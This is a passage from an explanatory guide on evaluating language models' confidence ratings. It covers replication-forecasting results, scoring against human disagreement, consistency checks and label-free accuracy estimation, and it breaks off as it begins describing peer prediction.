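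The main measure was the Brier score, for which lower is better. A team that wrote 0.5 for every claim would score exactly 0.25.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top fifth of scores | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
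| Replication rate, bottom fifth of scores | | 33% | 29% |

Teams could submit more than one set of scores, and these figures use each team's best set, so they overstate how well the teams did. In round one, even the best of 30 sets did worse than giving every claim a score of 0.5. Claims that received high scores replicated about half the time, as did claims that received low ones.

The Center for Open Science gave the teams the round-one outcomes to train on before round two. The median AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.66, according to the preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*. Calibration also improved, though claims with the highest scores still replicated less often than predicted. The Center wants models to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone relies on them to evaluate research.

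The claims in round three came from another project, on health behaviour. Claims with higher scores still replicated more often, but the highest scores were well above the actual replication rates. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams may have expected the higher replication rate of the earlier rounds, and also mentions the new source and the small sample. The small sample alone could explain a lot. If a typical score is 0.15 away from 0.5, chance can move a team's Brier score on 41 claims by nearly 0.05 in either direction, so a team with a modest real advantage could easily finish above 0.25. All 15 teams also scored the same 41 claims, so an unlucky set would have worsened many teams' results at once.

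The 0.25 baseline suits these claims only because about half of them replicated. For other batches, the tester should compare the ratings with a constant equal to the overall share of yeses, as in the ConfidenceBench table.

Training on outcomes has helped language models elsewhere. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), the models' Brier scores fell from about 0.25–0.26 before training to 0.16–0.21 afterwards. Those scores came from the models' token probabilities, not from written ratings.

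### What a failed replication leaves open

A true claim can fail to replicate because the new study misses a real effect by chance, has a poor design, or differs from the original in a way that nobody thought important. Tyner and colleagues ask how someone should now repeat a 2009 experiment on American political behaviour that used President Obama as its example. The new study could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice would test a slightly different claim.

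The replications were large enough, on average, to detect an effect of the original size almost every time. But their median effect was a correlation of only 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies, and they might well miss an effect that small. A failed replication could therefore lead to a "no" for "this effect exists" even when that claim is true, although "no" would be the right answer for "this effect is as large as the paper reports".

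The definition of success matters even more. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A model with an average confidence of 50% would look overconfident by 21 points under the strictest definition and underconfident by 25 under the most lenient. The most lenient definition pools the new data with the original study's, so the result being tested counts as part of the evidence for success.

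A confidence score for a replication is best read as a forecast of whether that replication will succeed. Working out the probability that the claim is true also requires an estimate of how often true and false claims replicate, and those rates are uncertain.

### Which claims get a result, and when

The SCORE researchers selected 1,500 of the 3,900 papers as eligible for replication. They started on 198 and finished 164, about 4% of the 3,900. The selection was random until they had to find people with the skills and resources to run each study. Psychology's share of the papers then rose from about a quarter to more than a third, while the shares of education and political science fell. The claims were also all positive findings, such as "this treatment has an effect", so the results don't cover claims that something has no effect. If a model's ratings of 4 are accurate for claims that a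 psychologist can test in a few weeks, that is weak evidence that they are accurate for claims about the fall of ancient states.

Waiting for evidence to appear by itself gives an even smaller sample. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* follows the 682 reviews that Cochrane published in 2010. By June 2017, only 293 had been updated, and only 77 of those updates added new trials to the main analysis, including 17 where the new trials were not in English. Another 111 updates had a main analysis but added no trials to it. Scoring these 111 as stable would be a mistake, because no new trials had tested them.

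By the time such results arrive, the developer has usually replaced the model. SCORE took about seven years from start to publication, so a tester who had registered a language model's ratings at the beginning would now have an assessment of a model no longer in use. Saving the claims and having a newer model rate them doesn't fully solve this, because the newer model may have been trained on the results.

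Two methods are faster. The Challenge used replications that researchers had finished but not yet published, so the wait was short and the answers were still hidden. A tester can also collect results that appeared after the model's training ended and ask the model for ratings with web access switched off. Both methods work only while the results are absent from the model's training text, and both work best in subjects where results appear often. The historian may have to choose between a small test of the current model and a larger test of an old one.

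### A form to complete before the result arrives

The example below registers one claim from a batch. The lake and the core are invented, and the error rates come from the worked example above.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and rating | "Average rainfall around the lake was at least 20% lower in 1200–1150 BC than in 1300–1250 BC." Rated 4. |
| How the model gave the rating | Exact model version, full prompt, date, and whether it could search the web |
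| Result to look for | The first published rainfall estimate from the new sediment core |
| What counts as yes | An estimated fall of at least 20%, with a 95% interval that excludes no change |
| What counts as no | Any other estimate for the two periods |
| What counts as no result | No publication by 31 December 2028, or layers that the team can't date to within 25 years |
| Why the evidence is new | The claim's sources didn't use this core, and the model can't have seen its results |
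| Error rates | A yes for about 80% of true claims (plausible range 70–90%) and 10% of false ones (5–20%) |
| Expected share of yeses | 17%, 31%, 45%, 59% and 73% for ratings 1 to 5 |
| Who marks the result | Two people who can't see the ratings |
| Comparison | The Brier score from stating the batch's overall share of yeses for every claim |

The tester should store the completed form somewhere that dates it and prevents later changes. For the Brier score, each rating stands for its expected share of yeses, so the 4 in the example counts as 0.59, not 0.7.

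Claims with no result need their own count at each rating because they leave a range of possible values for the share of yeses, as the unmarked 4s did earlier. Suppose 100 claims get a 5, and 40 of them have a yes, 15 a no and 45 no result. Of the 55 with results, 73% have a yes, which matches the expected share, but the share for all 100 could be anywhere from 40% to 85%.

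## Scoring confidence where informed people disagree

If historians mean different things by "primary", later evidence can't settle what the primary cause of the Bronze Age collapse was. Testers often create an answer key for such questions by asking several people and treating the most common answer as correct, but this can make good confidence ratings look bad.

### Why a majority vote penalises an accurate model

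Suppose that on each of 100 questions, 60% of historians would choose answer A and 40% would choose B. A model matches this split by reporting 60% confidence in A every time. If the majority answer counts as correct, the model is right on all 100 questions and looks underconfident by 40 points. A model that reported 100% confidence in A would look perfectly calibrated, although its ratings would not reflect the disagreement at all.

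Baan, Aziz and colleagues argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) that this is a flaw in the test, not the model. The usual definition of calibration assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. A vote makes that assumption look true by marking an answer with 60% support as "correct".

"Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree" used ChaosNLI to show that expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, can penalize a model for matching human disagreement. ChaosNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for which 100 people each judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. A hypothetical model that reported the exact share of votes for each answer had an ECE of 0.25, while RoBERTa, a real and much less accurate language model, had an ECE of 0.14. ChaosNLI's creators chose pairs on which an earlier group of five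 people had disagreed, so the penalty would be smaller on ordinary data.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model with the full spread of human judgements, one question at a time. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over answers of |model's probability − share of people who chose the answer|

It is 0 when the model matches people exactly and 1 when they have nothing in common. Here are the scores for the two models in the 60/40 example:

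| Measure | Model that reports 60% for A | Model that reports 100% for A |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, majority answer as key | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier score, majority answer as key | 0.16 | 0 |
| ECE, one random historian per question as key | about 0 | about 0.40 |
| Distance from the full spread | 0 | 0.40 |

Marking each answer against one randomly chosen historian also removes the penalty, but it can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose 90% of historians choose A on half the questions and 30% choose it on the other half, and a model reports 60% for A throughout. A randomly chosen historian will choose A 60% of the time, so the model looks calibrated. But its confidence is off by 30 percentage points on every question, which shows up only when it is compared with the share of historians who choose A on each question.

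For a claim that people either accept or reject, the distance is the gap between the stated probability and the share of people who accept it. On the five-point scale, a 3 stands for 50% and a 4 for 70%. If 60% of people accept the claim, both ratings are off by 0.1, so even a model that always picks the best available rating can be off by that much.

### How many people a spread needs

A small panel gives a poor estimate of the spread of opinion. If 60% of historians favor A and 40% favor B, a panel of five will have a majority for B about 32% of the time. If 12 of 20 historians choose A, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 39% to 78%. Even a model that reported the true share exactly would differ by chance from a panel of 20 by about 9 percentage points on average, and from a panel of 100 by about 4.

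Baan and colleagues tested how low the distance can realistically go by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each sentence pair, treating them as a model's prediction, and scoring them against all 100. Two such samples had almost the same pattern of errors, while RoBERTa had many much larger errors. The comparison slightly favours the human samples because their votes are also part of the standard, but that advantage is far too small to explain the difference.

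Some of the spread may also be error. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) separates slips of attention from variation that remains when people give their best judgement, because a question is ambiguous or several answers are plausible. Slips make opinion look more divided than it is. If 90% of careful people would accept a claim, but a tenth of the panel accepts or rejects it at random, the observed share falls to 86%. A tester can estimate how common slips are by asking some people the same question twice.

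### Recalibrating on majority votes

Majority votes do more harm when a tester uses them to correct a model's confidence. With a known-answer set, a tester might replace each rating with its observed accuracy. Doing the same with majority votes would turn every accurate 60% in the example into a false 100%.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, showed that calibrating a model to majority labels can make it less calibrated to the true label proportions. They used an artificial dataset with three groups of points. Points in two groups had only one possible label, while those in the middle group had a 70% chance of one label and 30% of another. They trained a small model on the majority labels and then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number to make all its probabilities more or less extreme. Expected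 calibration error (ECE) fell from 3.25% to 1.11% against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn at random in the true proportions. Two other standard corrections did about as badly.

With real human votes, scoring against the majority label exaggerates the benefit of a correction even when the correction does no harm. After Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, its expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority label fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human votes only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction reduced the number of sentence pairs with very large errors, but also the number with almost no error.

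The remedy is to fit the correction to individual judgements. Across four collections of images and text, Tao and colleagues' best method had 55–87% less error than ordinary temperature scaling when they scored both against the spread of labels. Two of the four collections used simulated disagreement among doctors. A simpler version that used only one randomly drawn judgement per item worked about as well as one that used the whole spread.

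These corrections apply to a classifier's internal probabilities, but the same reasoning should hold for written ratings. A tester who can collect 500 judgements, and only wants to know how much agreement a rating of 4 corresponds to on average, could therefore ask one person about each of 500 claims. To find out which claims the model misjudges, the tester would need to ask many people about each claim.

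### Questions with several acceptable answers

People can also choose different answers without disagreeing. If a question asks for "a cause" of the Bronze Age collapse, one historian may write "drought" and another "invasion", and each may accept the other's answer.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built a test called MACE to study such questions. It has 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, such as naming someone who won a given award between two dates. Widening the dates adds correct answers without changing the kind of question. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta:

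| Correct answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Confidence based on repeated answers | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Confidence the model stated | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Confidence fell as the questions got easier. In the table, the measure based on repeated answers fell much further than stated confidence, because it counts a switch from one correct answer to another as doubt. If a model answers a question about headache drugs 20 times and names one suitable drug six times and another 12 times, 18 answers are correct, but the first drug appears in only 30% of all 20.

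The model's stated confidence hardly changed. This doesn't show good calibration, because its confidence was already about 47 points too high on questions with one answer. On a five-point scale, all four averages would be a 5. The result also depended on how the researchers asked. When the model had to list several candidate answers with a confidence for each, its confidence fell from 81.9% to 56.9%, the largest drop of any method they tested on it. The tested models are at least a generation old, so these confidence levels may not apply to current ones.

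The same problem affects people who mark answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items whose grading criteria have several valid interpretations in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A person who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a comment still has to pick one if the form allows only one choice. If a model that would also accept either label picks the other one, the two will seem to disagree.

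An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows how this can change which model looks best at judging. The researchers compared five models with people who had rated the toxicity of online comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the majority vote most often. They then asked how often each model's decision to allow or block a comment would match people's, if a comment counted as toxic whenever at least half of the people would accept that label.

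Which model matched people's decisions better depended on what people would have said if they could have chosen more than one label. If nobody who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", Claude matched people's decisions on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% would have accepted it, Claude matched 55% and Mistral Small 84%. The real percentage is unknown because the original form allowed only one label, and those forced choices don't contain enough information to show which model was better.

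A better form lets people select every answer they find acceptable, or adds an option such as "either is reasonable". In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item on a form that covered all the possibilities worked as well as three on a form that didn't. To score confidence, the tester can then compare a model's stated probability with the share of people who accept its answer, whether or not it was their first choice. The prompt should define "correct" in the same way, since a model that is predicting the most popular answer should give lower ratings.

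### A worse model or a worse standard

Models usually look worse on items that divide people. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, measured this for a task at Khan Academy, an education non-profit. Three small models read high-school students' conversations with a chatbot about maths problems and decided whether each student had shown a particular kind of understanding. After each decision, the model gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that the decision was correct. Three experts had judged the same 2,100 cases, and Burleigh used their majority verdict as the key. The experts were unanimous on 1,887 cases and split two to one on 213.

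| Model | AUROC, unanimous | AUROC, split | ECE, unanimous | ECE, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.876 | 0.620 | 0.051 | 0.209 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.778 | 0.595 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.066 | 0.374 |

One explanation is that the split decisions are harder and the models' confidence doesn't fall enough to reflect that. Claude Haiku's average confidence fell only from 91% to 83%. Its ECE implies that it matched the majority on at least 62% of the split decisions. If it matched on exactly 62% and the majority was always right, it was overconfident by 21 points.

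The other explanation is that the key is less accurate. In a two-to-one split, the dissenting vote in effect cancels one of the others, so the majority verdict is about as reliable as one expert's opinion. Suppose that verdict is right 69% of the time and its errors are unrelated to Haiku's. Haiku could then be right 83% of the time, matching its stated confidence, and still agree with the key on only 62% of decisions, because both would be right 57% of the time and both wrong 5%. The same errors in the key would cut an AUROC of 0.876 to just under 0.6, close to the 0.620 in the table. A bad key could therefore account for nearly all of Haiku's decline, even if Haiku's confidence were as informative as before.

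Burleigh concludes that the models' uncertainty on split decisions is at least partly appropriate. All three models were less confident when the experts disagreed, and Haiku was also less confident about decisions that took the experts longer. But Burleigh notes that long conversations might slow people down and also lower a model's confidence, even if the model hasn't detected the ambiguity that divided the experts.

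To tell the explanations apart, the tester needs more reliable verdicts on the same items. Another 15 experts could judge each of the 213 split decisions without seeing the earlier verdicts. Where nearly all of them agree, the original split was probably due to a mistake, and the tester can mark the model against the new verdict. If Haiku's AUROC on these items returns to about 0.88, errors in the old key caused the low score. If it stays near 0.62, the model is worse at judging its own answers on them. Where the 15 experts are also divided, there may be no single correct verdict, and the tester should compare the model's confidence with how divided the experts are.

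Asking some of the new experts for their own confidence would also help. If their ratings predict the new verdicts no better than Haiku's do, the items are hard for everyone.

A tester shouldn't just drop the items that experts disagree on, although that would improve the scores. Unanimity among three experts is also weak evidence that an item is clear. If 70% of all experts would say yes, three picked at random will still agree with each other 37% of the time.

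### Questions of value and interpretation

Adding more experts may not help if the question is unclear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction lacks the context needed to tell what someone meant, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. "Primary cause" is vague, so the historian could instead ask whether the collapse would have happened without the drought. That is still hard to answer, but historians who disagree would be disagreeing about the same question.

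Rewording won't remove every disagreement. Two people could know all the facts about a museum's collection and still disagree about whether museums should return human remains to any descendants who ask for them. Some philosophers think such questions have correct answers regardless of what anyone believes. If so, calibration has its usual meaning, but nobody has the answer key. Others think these questions have no correct answers, so there is no share of correct answers for a rating to match. Either way, a tester can't measure calibration against the truth and has to choose another target.

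**The present spread of expert opinion** is the easiest target to measure. If 60% of a panel of museum curators accept the claim, a model that reports 60% gets a perfect score. This target fits an earlier suggestion, cited by Plank, that "acceptability" may be a more useful idea than right and wrong where there is no real ground truth.

One objection to scoring a model against expert opinion is that it gets full marks for repeating what experts think, even if they are mistaken. Most geologists in the 1930s rejected continental drift. A model at the time that rated the theory a 4 because the evidence was strong would have scored much worse than one that rated it a 1. The problem may be worse on moral questions, because there may never be a discovery that exposes the experts' error.

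Predicting expert opinion is useful as long as nobody mistakes the prediction for the model's confidence that a claim is true. Someone about to present a claim as settled needs to know that 40% of experts reject it, whoever is right. To avoid the confusion, the prompt has to ask "what share of museum curators would accept this claim?" rather than how confident the model is that the claim is true, and readers have to see the number with that label. The tester can also ask for both numbers and compare only the predicted share with the panel, so that the model isn't penalized for disagreeing with the experts.

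The tester could score the model against the experts' views after further reflection, which gives the experts a chance to correct some of their mistakes. The tester could ask the panel once, give everyone the best arguments on each side and a week to consider them, and ask again. If support rises from 60% to 75%, a model that reported 75% at the start scores better than one that reported 60%.

When people answer again after considering arguments, the result depends on who picks the arguments and how long people have. People may also change their minds to fit in with the group, so the second round of answers should be private. Even then, the tester has measured opinion after only one week of reflection. Nobody can observe the opinion people would reach with unlimited time and perfect information, though it is a more attractive standard.

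**The strength of the arguments** is the standard that depends least on counting opinions. People who disagree about returning remains might still agree that one argument relies on a false statement about the law, or that another ignores an obvious objection. Assessors could grade the arguments for and against each claim without seeing the model's ratings. The tester could then check whether the model gives higher ratings to claims with a stronger case.

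Grading the strength of arguments can only test the order of the ratings, because no rule converts "a fairly strong argument" into 70%, just as none converts the IPCC's "robust evidence" into a probability. Assessors also tend to give higher grades to arguments for conclusions they already hold, so the tester should use assessors from each side and report how far the two sides' grades differ. If each side gives high grades only to its own arguments, the grades just reflect the assessors' existing opinions.

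For most purposes, the current spread of informed opinion seems the best target for a number, because it is the only one a tester can measure directly and repeatedly. The model can describe the arguments in words and decline to give an ordinary confidence rating.

### How the choice of panel changes the score

A spread of opinion is always the opinion of a particular group. In an invented example, 85% of climate scientists but only 35% of archaeologists accept that drought was the primary cause of the Bronze Age collapse. One model rates the claim 4 (70%) and another rates it 2 (30%).

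| Panel | Share who accept the claim | Gap for a rating of 4 | Gap for a rating of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | 85% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Archaeologists | 35% | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Half of each | 60% | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The first model scores better with climate scientists, and the second scores better with archaeologists. The first also scores better on the mixed panel, where its gap is smaller than with either group alone, even though its rating describes neither group well. A tester who chose the panel after seeing the ratings could make either model look better. The tester should therefore name the panel in advance, explain how its members qualify, and report results for each group as well as for the whole panel.

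Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, found a similar limit with real groups. In their main data, five online workers graded each Instagram comment for the severity of bullying. All five chose the same grade for only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments in the main comparison. Another 1,757 comments had no single most common grade, so an answer key based on that grade would have left out some of the most disputed cases. Models that matched the most common grade about equally often could differ greatly in how well they matched the spread of the workers' grades.

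A separate collection of texts judged for irony included the judges' gender. A model that predicted the spread of judgements matched both men and women better than one trained on majority votes. But it didn't narrow the gap in how well it matched the two groups, because it produced one spread for each text and couldn't represent men and women separately. When a panel's groups differ, the tester can ask the model for a separate estimate for each group, such as the share of archaeologists and the share of climate scientists who would accept a claim.

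## Tests that need no answer key

A historian may have no marked answers, no panel of experts and no new evidence coming, such as a sediment core. A tester can still check whether a model's ratings of related claims are consistent with each other, or compare several models' ratings, which can reveal more than how often the models agree. But each of these tests relies on an assumption in place of the answer key, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

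### Whether related ratings fit together

Suppose a model gives a 4 to the claim "a severe drought struck Anatolia around 1200 BC". In a new conversation, it also gives a 4 to "no severe drought struck Anatolia around 1200 BC". The provisional probability for a 4 is 0.7, so the two add up to 1.4, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Rounding can't explain the excess, because a 4 covers 60% to 80% and the total is therefore at least 1.2.

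The tester can measure this error precisely without knowing anything about ancient weather, because exactly one claim in each pair is true. If the model rates both claims a 4 in each of 100 such pairs, 100 of the 200 claims are true, so the accuracy of these 4s is 50%, not 70%. Their Brier score is (0.09 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.29 whichever claims are true. Rating every claim a 3 would have scored 0.25.

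That 50% covers the claims and their negations together, so the 100 original claims could all be true or all be false.

A claim that two things are both true can't be more probable than either one alone. Suppose the model gives the drought claim a 3 but gives "a severe drought struck Anatolia around 1200 BC and the Hittite court ran out of grain" a 5. The longer claim can be true only if the shorter one is, so its rating shouldn't be higher, even if the added detail makes a better story. The probability of the combined claim also has a lower limit. If each part has a probability of 0.7, the chance that both are true is at least 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, so a rating of 1 would be too low.

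Asking about rival answers is another good check. The historian could ask in one conversation whether drought was the primary cause of the collapse, then ask the same about invasion and earthquakes in two separate conversations. At most one of the three claims can be true, so if all three get a 4, no more than a third of those 4s went to true claims.

These checks assume the tester has the logic right. "Drought caused the collapse" and "invasion caused the collapse" aren't negations of each other, since both could have contributed. The arithmetic also assumes the ratings represent probabilities. If they describe the strength of the evidence instead, a 2 for a claim and a 2 for its negation just mean there isn't much evidence either way.

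The ratings for a claim and its negation should add up to 6, but a tester should tolerate small mismatches. A model might give a claim a 62% probability in one conversation and its negation 42% in another. Together these exceed 100% by only four percentage points, but on the five-point scale they become a 4 and a 3, which total 7. A sensible rule is to accept totals from 5 to 7 and count any other total as a failure.

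### From chess positions to forecasts

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method for testing models whose individual decisions nobody can grade. The tester finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the model's answers are related in the same way. If they aren't, at least one answer is wrong, but the check doesn't show which one.

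Their clearest example is Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It gives each position a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If the two players swap positions, the value for the player about to move should stay the same. It changed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions from a database of games. Leela did worse on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, which can be rotated or reflected without affecting the game. The value changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A deliberate search for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

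An excellent player can still contradict itself, so incoherent ratings are a reason to distrust those ratings but don't show that a model is poor overall.

Fluri and colleagues found that language models broke simpler rules. GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more willing to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's history.

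Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether models with more coherent forecasts are also more accurate. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 questions based on news articles, all about events in mid-2024, after the models' training had ended. Because the outcomes were known, the researchers could compare each model's coherence with its Brier score. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini.

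One of their measures of incoherence is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. If the model gives a claim probability p and its negation probability q, then:

guaranteed profit = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The profit is zero when p and q add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, where Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for failure. Two ratings of 4 give a profit of 0.17. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed more than half of the negation checks.

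The researchers applied ten rules. The table shows how strongly models' incoherence under some of these rules correlated with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that the more coherent models tended to forecast better.

| Rule | What has to hold | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | "A and B" is no more likely than A or than B, and not too unlikely given both | 0.68 | 0.54 |
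| Rewording | The same question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule did best. If a drought gets a 3 (0.5), and a grain shortage given a drought gets a 4 (0.7), then "a drought and a grain shortage" has a probability of 0.35 and should get a 2. This rule is harder to satisfy by accident than the negation rule. A model that answered 50% to everything would pass seven of the ten rules, including negation, but would fail the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. That may partly explain why negation was such an unreliable guide.

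These correlations are weaker evidence for coherence checks than they seem. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few models, and better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a standard knowledge test (MMLU) correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not much lower than the ten rules combined. The correlations also compare whole models, so they could help someone choose a forecaster but don't show which of that model's ratings of 4 to trust.

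Making a model more coherent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate either. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy a given rule, the forecasts did better on that rule, but not reliably better on other rules or in accuracy. A tester who trains a model to pass these checks can no longer treat a pass as good evidence.

Testers now use the method mainly to compare models on questions whose answers are years away. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on forecasts of events that will be settled by 2028, and nobody can calculate a Brier score for those forecasts until then. The method also works on quantities. For example, a tester can ask how many species a genus of birds contains and, in a separate conversation, how many its family contains. If the first number is larger, at least one of the answers is wrong.

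### A coherent set of wrong ratings

A model can pass every check even if all its beliefs are wrong. In an invented example, a city suffered a drought but no earthquake or invasion. The model has learned a false history in which the city suffered an earthquake and an invasion but no drought.

| Claim | Truth | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A drought struck the city | True | 1 |
| No drought struck the city | False | 5 |
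| An earthquake struck the city | False | 5 |
| Invaders attacked the city | False | 5 |
| An earthquake struck the city and invaders attacked it | False | 5 |

The first two ratings add up to 6, and the last is no higher than the ratings of its two parts. The five ratings are consistent with each other, but every one is on the wrong side of the midpoint. This can happen because coherent ratings only have to fit some possible world, not necessarily the real one.

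### Estimating accuracy from the pattern of votes

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It is easiest to follow with yes-or-no judgements, so suppose three models rate the same 1,000 claims and the tester counts a 4 or 5 as a yes and anything lower as a no. The usual procedure alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters' errors:

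1. Treat the majority verdict on each claim as provisionally correct.
2. Use those verdicts to estimate how often each model says yes to true claims and how often it says yes to false ones.
3. Recalculate the probability that each claim is true, giving more weight to the models that seem to make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This can work only if the votes provide at least as many independent frequencies as there are unknowns. Three models voting yes or no on each claim can produce eight patterns of votes. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of claims that are true, and two rates for each model (how often it says yes to true claims and how often it says yes to false ones).

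Seven equations can be enough to find seven unknowns, but writing the equations takes an assumption. The models' errors have to be independent given the truth. In other words, among the true claims, one model's mistake must make another's no more likely, and the same must hold among the false claims. The share of claims with three yeses is then:

T × a₁ × a₂ × a₃ + (1 − T) × b₁ × b₂ × b₃

Here T is the share of claims that are true, a₁ is how often the first model answers yes to a true claim, and b₁ is how often it answers yes to a false one. The other patterns have similar equations.

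Suppose the tester solves them and finds that 60% of the claims are true, and that each model answers yes to 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The third column below shows what this solution implies. The last column shows a different explanation, in which the votes are unrelated to the truth and only 30% of the claims are true.

| Yes votes | Claims | True claims, if errors are independent | True claims, if votes are unrelated to truth |
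|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 308 | 307 | 92 |
| 2 | 241 | 230 | 72 |
| 1 | 155 | 58 | 47 |
| 0 | 296 | 5 | 89 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 300 |

Nearly every claim with three yeses is true if errors are independent, but 70% of them are false in the other case. Both explanations fit the votes perfectly. The tester has already used all seven frequencies to find the seven unknowns, so no data is left to test whether errors are independent.

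Adding a fourth model would give 15 separate frequencies with only nine unknowns. The six extra frequencies could reveal that errors aren't independent, but couldn't prove independence. The explanation in the last column would still fit, since votes unrelated to the truth can form any pattern.

Even if the models' errors are independent, the equations have two solutions. The same votes would appear if 40% of the claims were true and each model answered yes to 10% of true claims and 80% of false ones. The tester has to rule out this second solution by assuming that the models do better than chance, or by knowing whether most of the claims are true.

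Independence is a poor assumption for language models, since different models often make the same mistakes. Even models with nothing in common would make correlated errors if some claims were harder than others, because they would all tend to get the hard ones wrong.

### What remains without independence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, work out what a tester can conclude when the models' errors may be related in any way. If the tester has only the votes, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. This follows from the explanation in the last column of the table, which works with any share in place of 30%.

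More votes don't help, whether from more models or from asking one model repeatedly. Assuming that true claims get at least as many yeses on average as false ones doesn't help either, because the two averages could still be equal.

Labels from outside do help. Suppose the tester has marked some similar items and found that a model says yes to at least a share a of the true ones and no to at least a share b of the false ones. If it says yes to a share m of all the items, then:

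highest possible share of true items = m / a

lowest possible share of true items = (m + b − 1) / b

The upper limit holds because the yeses to true items can't outnumber all the yeses. The lower limit holds because false items can account for only a limited number of yeses, so the rest must come from true items.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 chatbot responses, of which experts had judged 65.0% toxic. GPT-4 called 56.2% of them toxic. It caught 79.5% of the toxic responses and correctly cleared 87.1% of the others. Treating those two rates as minimums puts the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. A more cautious version, which allows for sampling error in the two rates, gives 46.8% to 74.4%. (If the rates were known exactly, the earlier correction for an imperfect stand-in would give a single figure, 65%.)

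Adding votes from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, which had judged the same responses, didn't narrow the range, because GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three. Keeping only the number of toxic votes for each response, and not which model cast them, widened the range to between 34.8% and 73.1%. A tester should therefore store each model's ratings separately.

The same formulas work for confidence ratings, with "correct" in place of "toxic". If they put the accuracy of a model's 4s between 50% and 71%, the 4s could be right 70% of the time, but not 80%. But the minimum rates have to hold for claims rated 4. A second model that catches most errors overall may miss the ones the first model was confident about.

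Labels can also make weak raters useful. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, points out that a judge who is right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, because the tester can reverse its verdicts. Without labels, nobody could tell which judge was which. Li used half of a set of 1,865 comparisons to learn how far to trust each of 174 automated judges. On the other half, the full panel gave better probabilities than the five most accurate judges did. But the typical probability for the right answer was about 99% either way, so this result is little evidence about questions that most of the panel gets wrong. Li's theory also assumes independent errors, although the full panel's advantage remained when Li removed closely related judges.

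### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Economists developed peer prediction to reward people for honest reports that nobody can verify, such as students' grades for each other's essays. Peer prediction scores each report by how much it helps predict other people's reports.

A simple version needs a source, a target and a predictor. Suppose two models have each written an answer about the Bronze Age collapse, and a third acts as the predictor:

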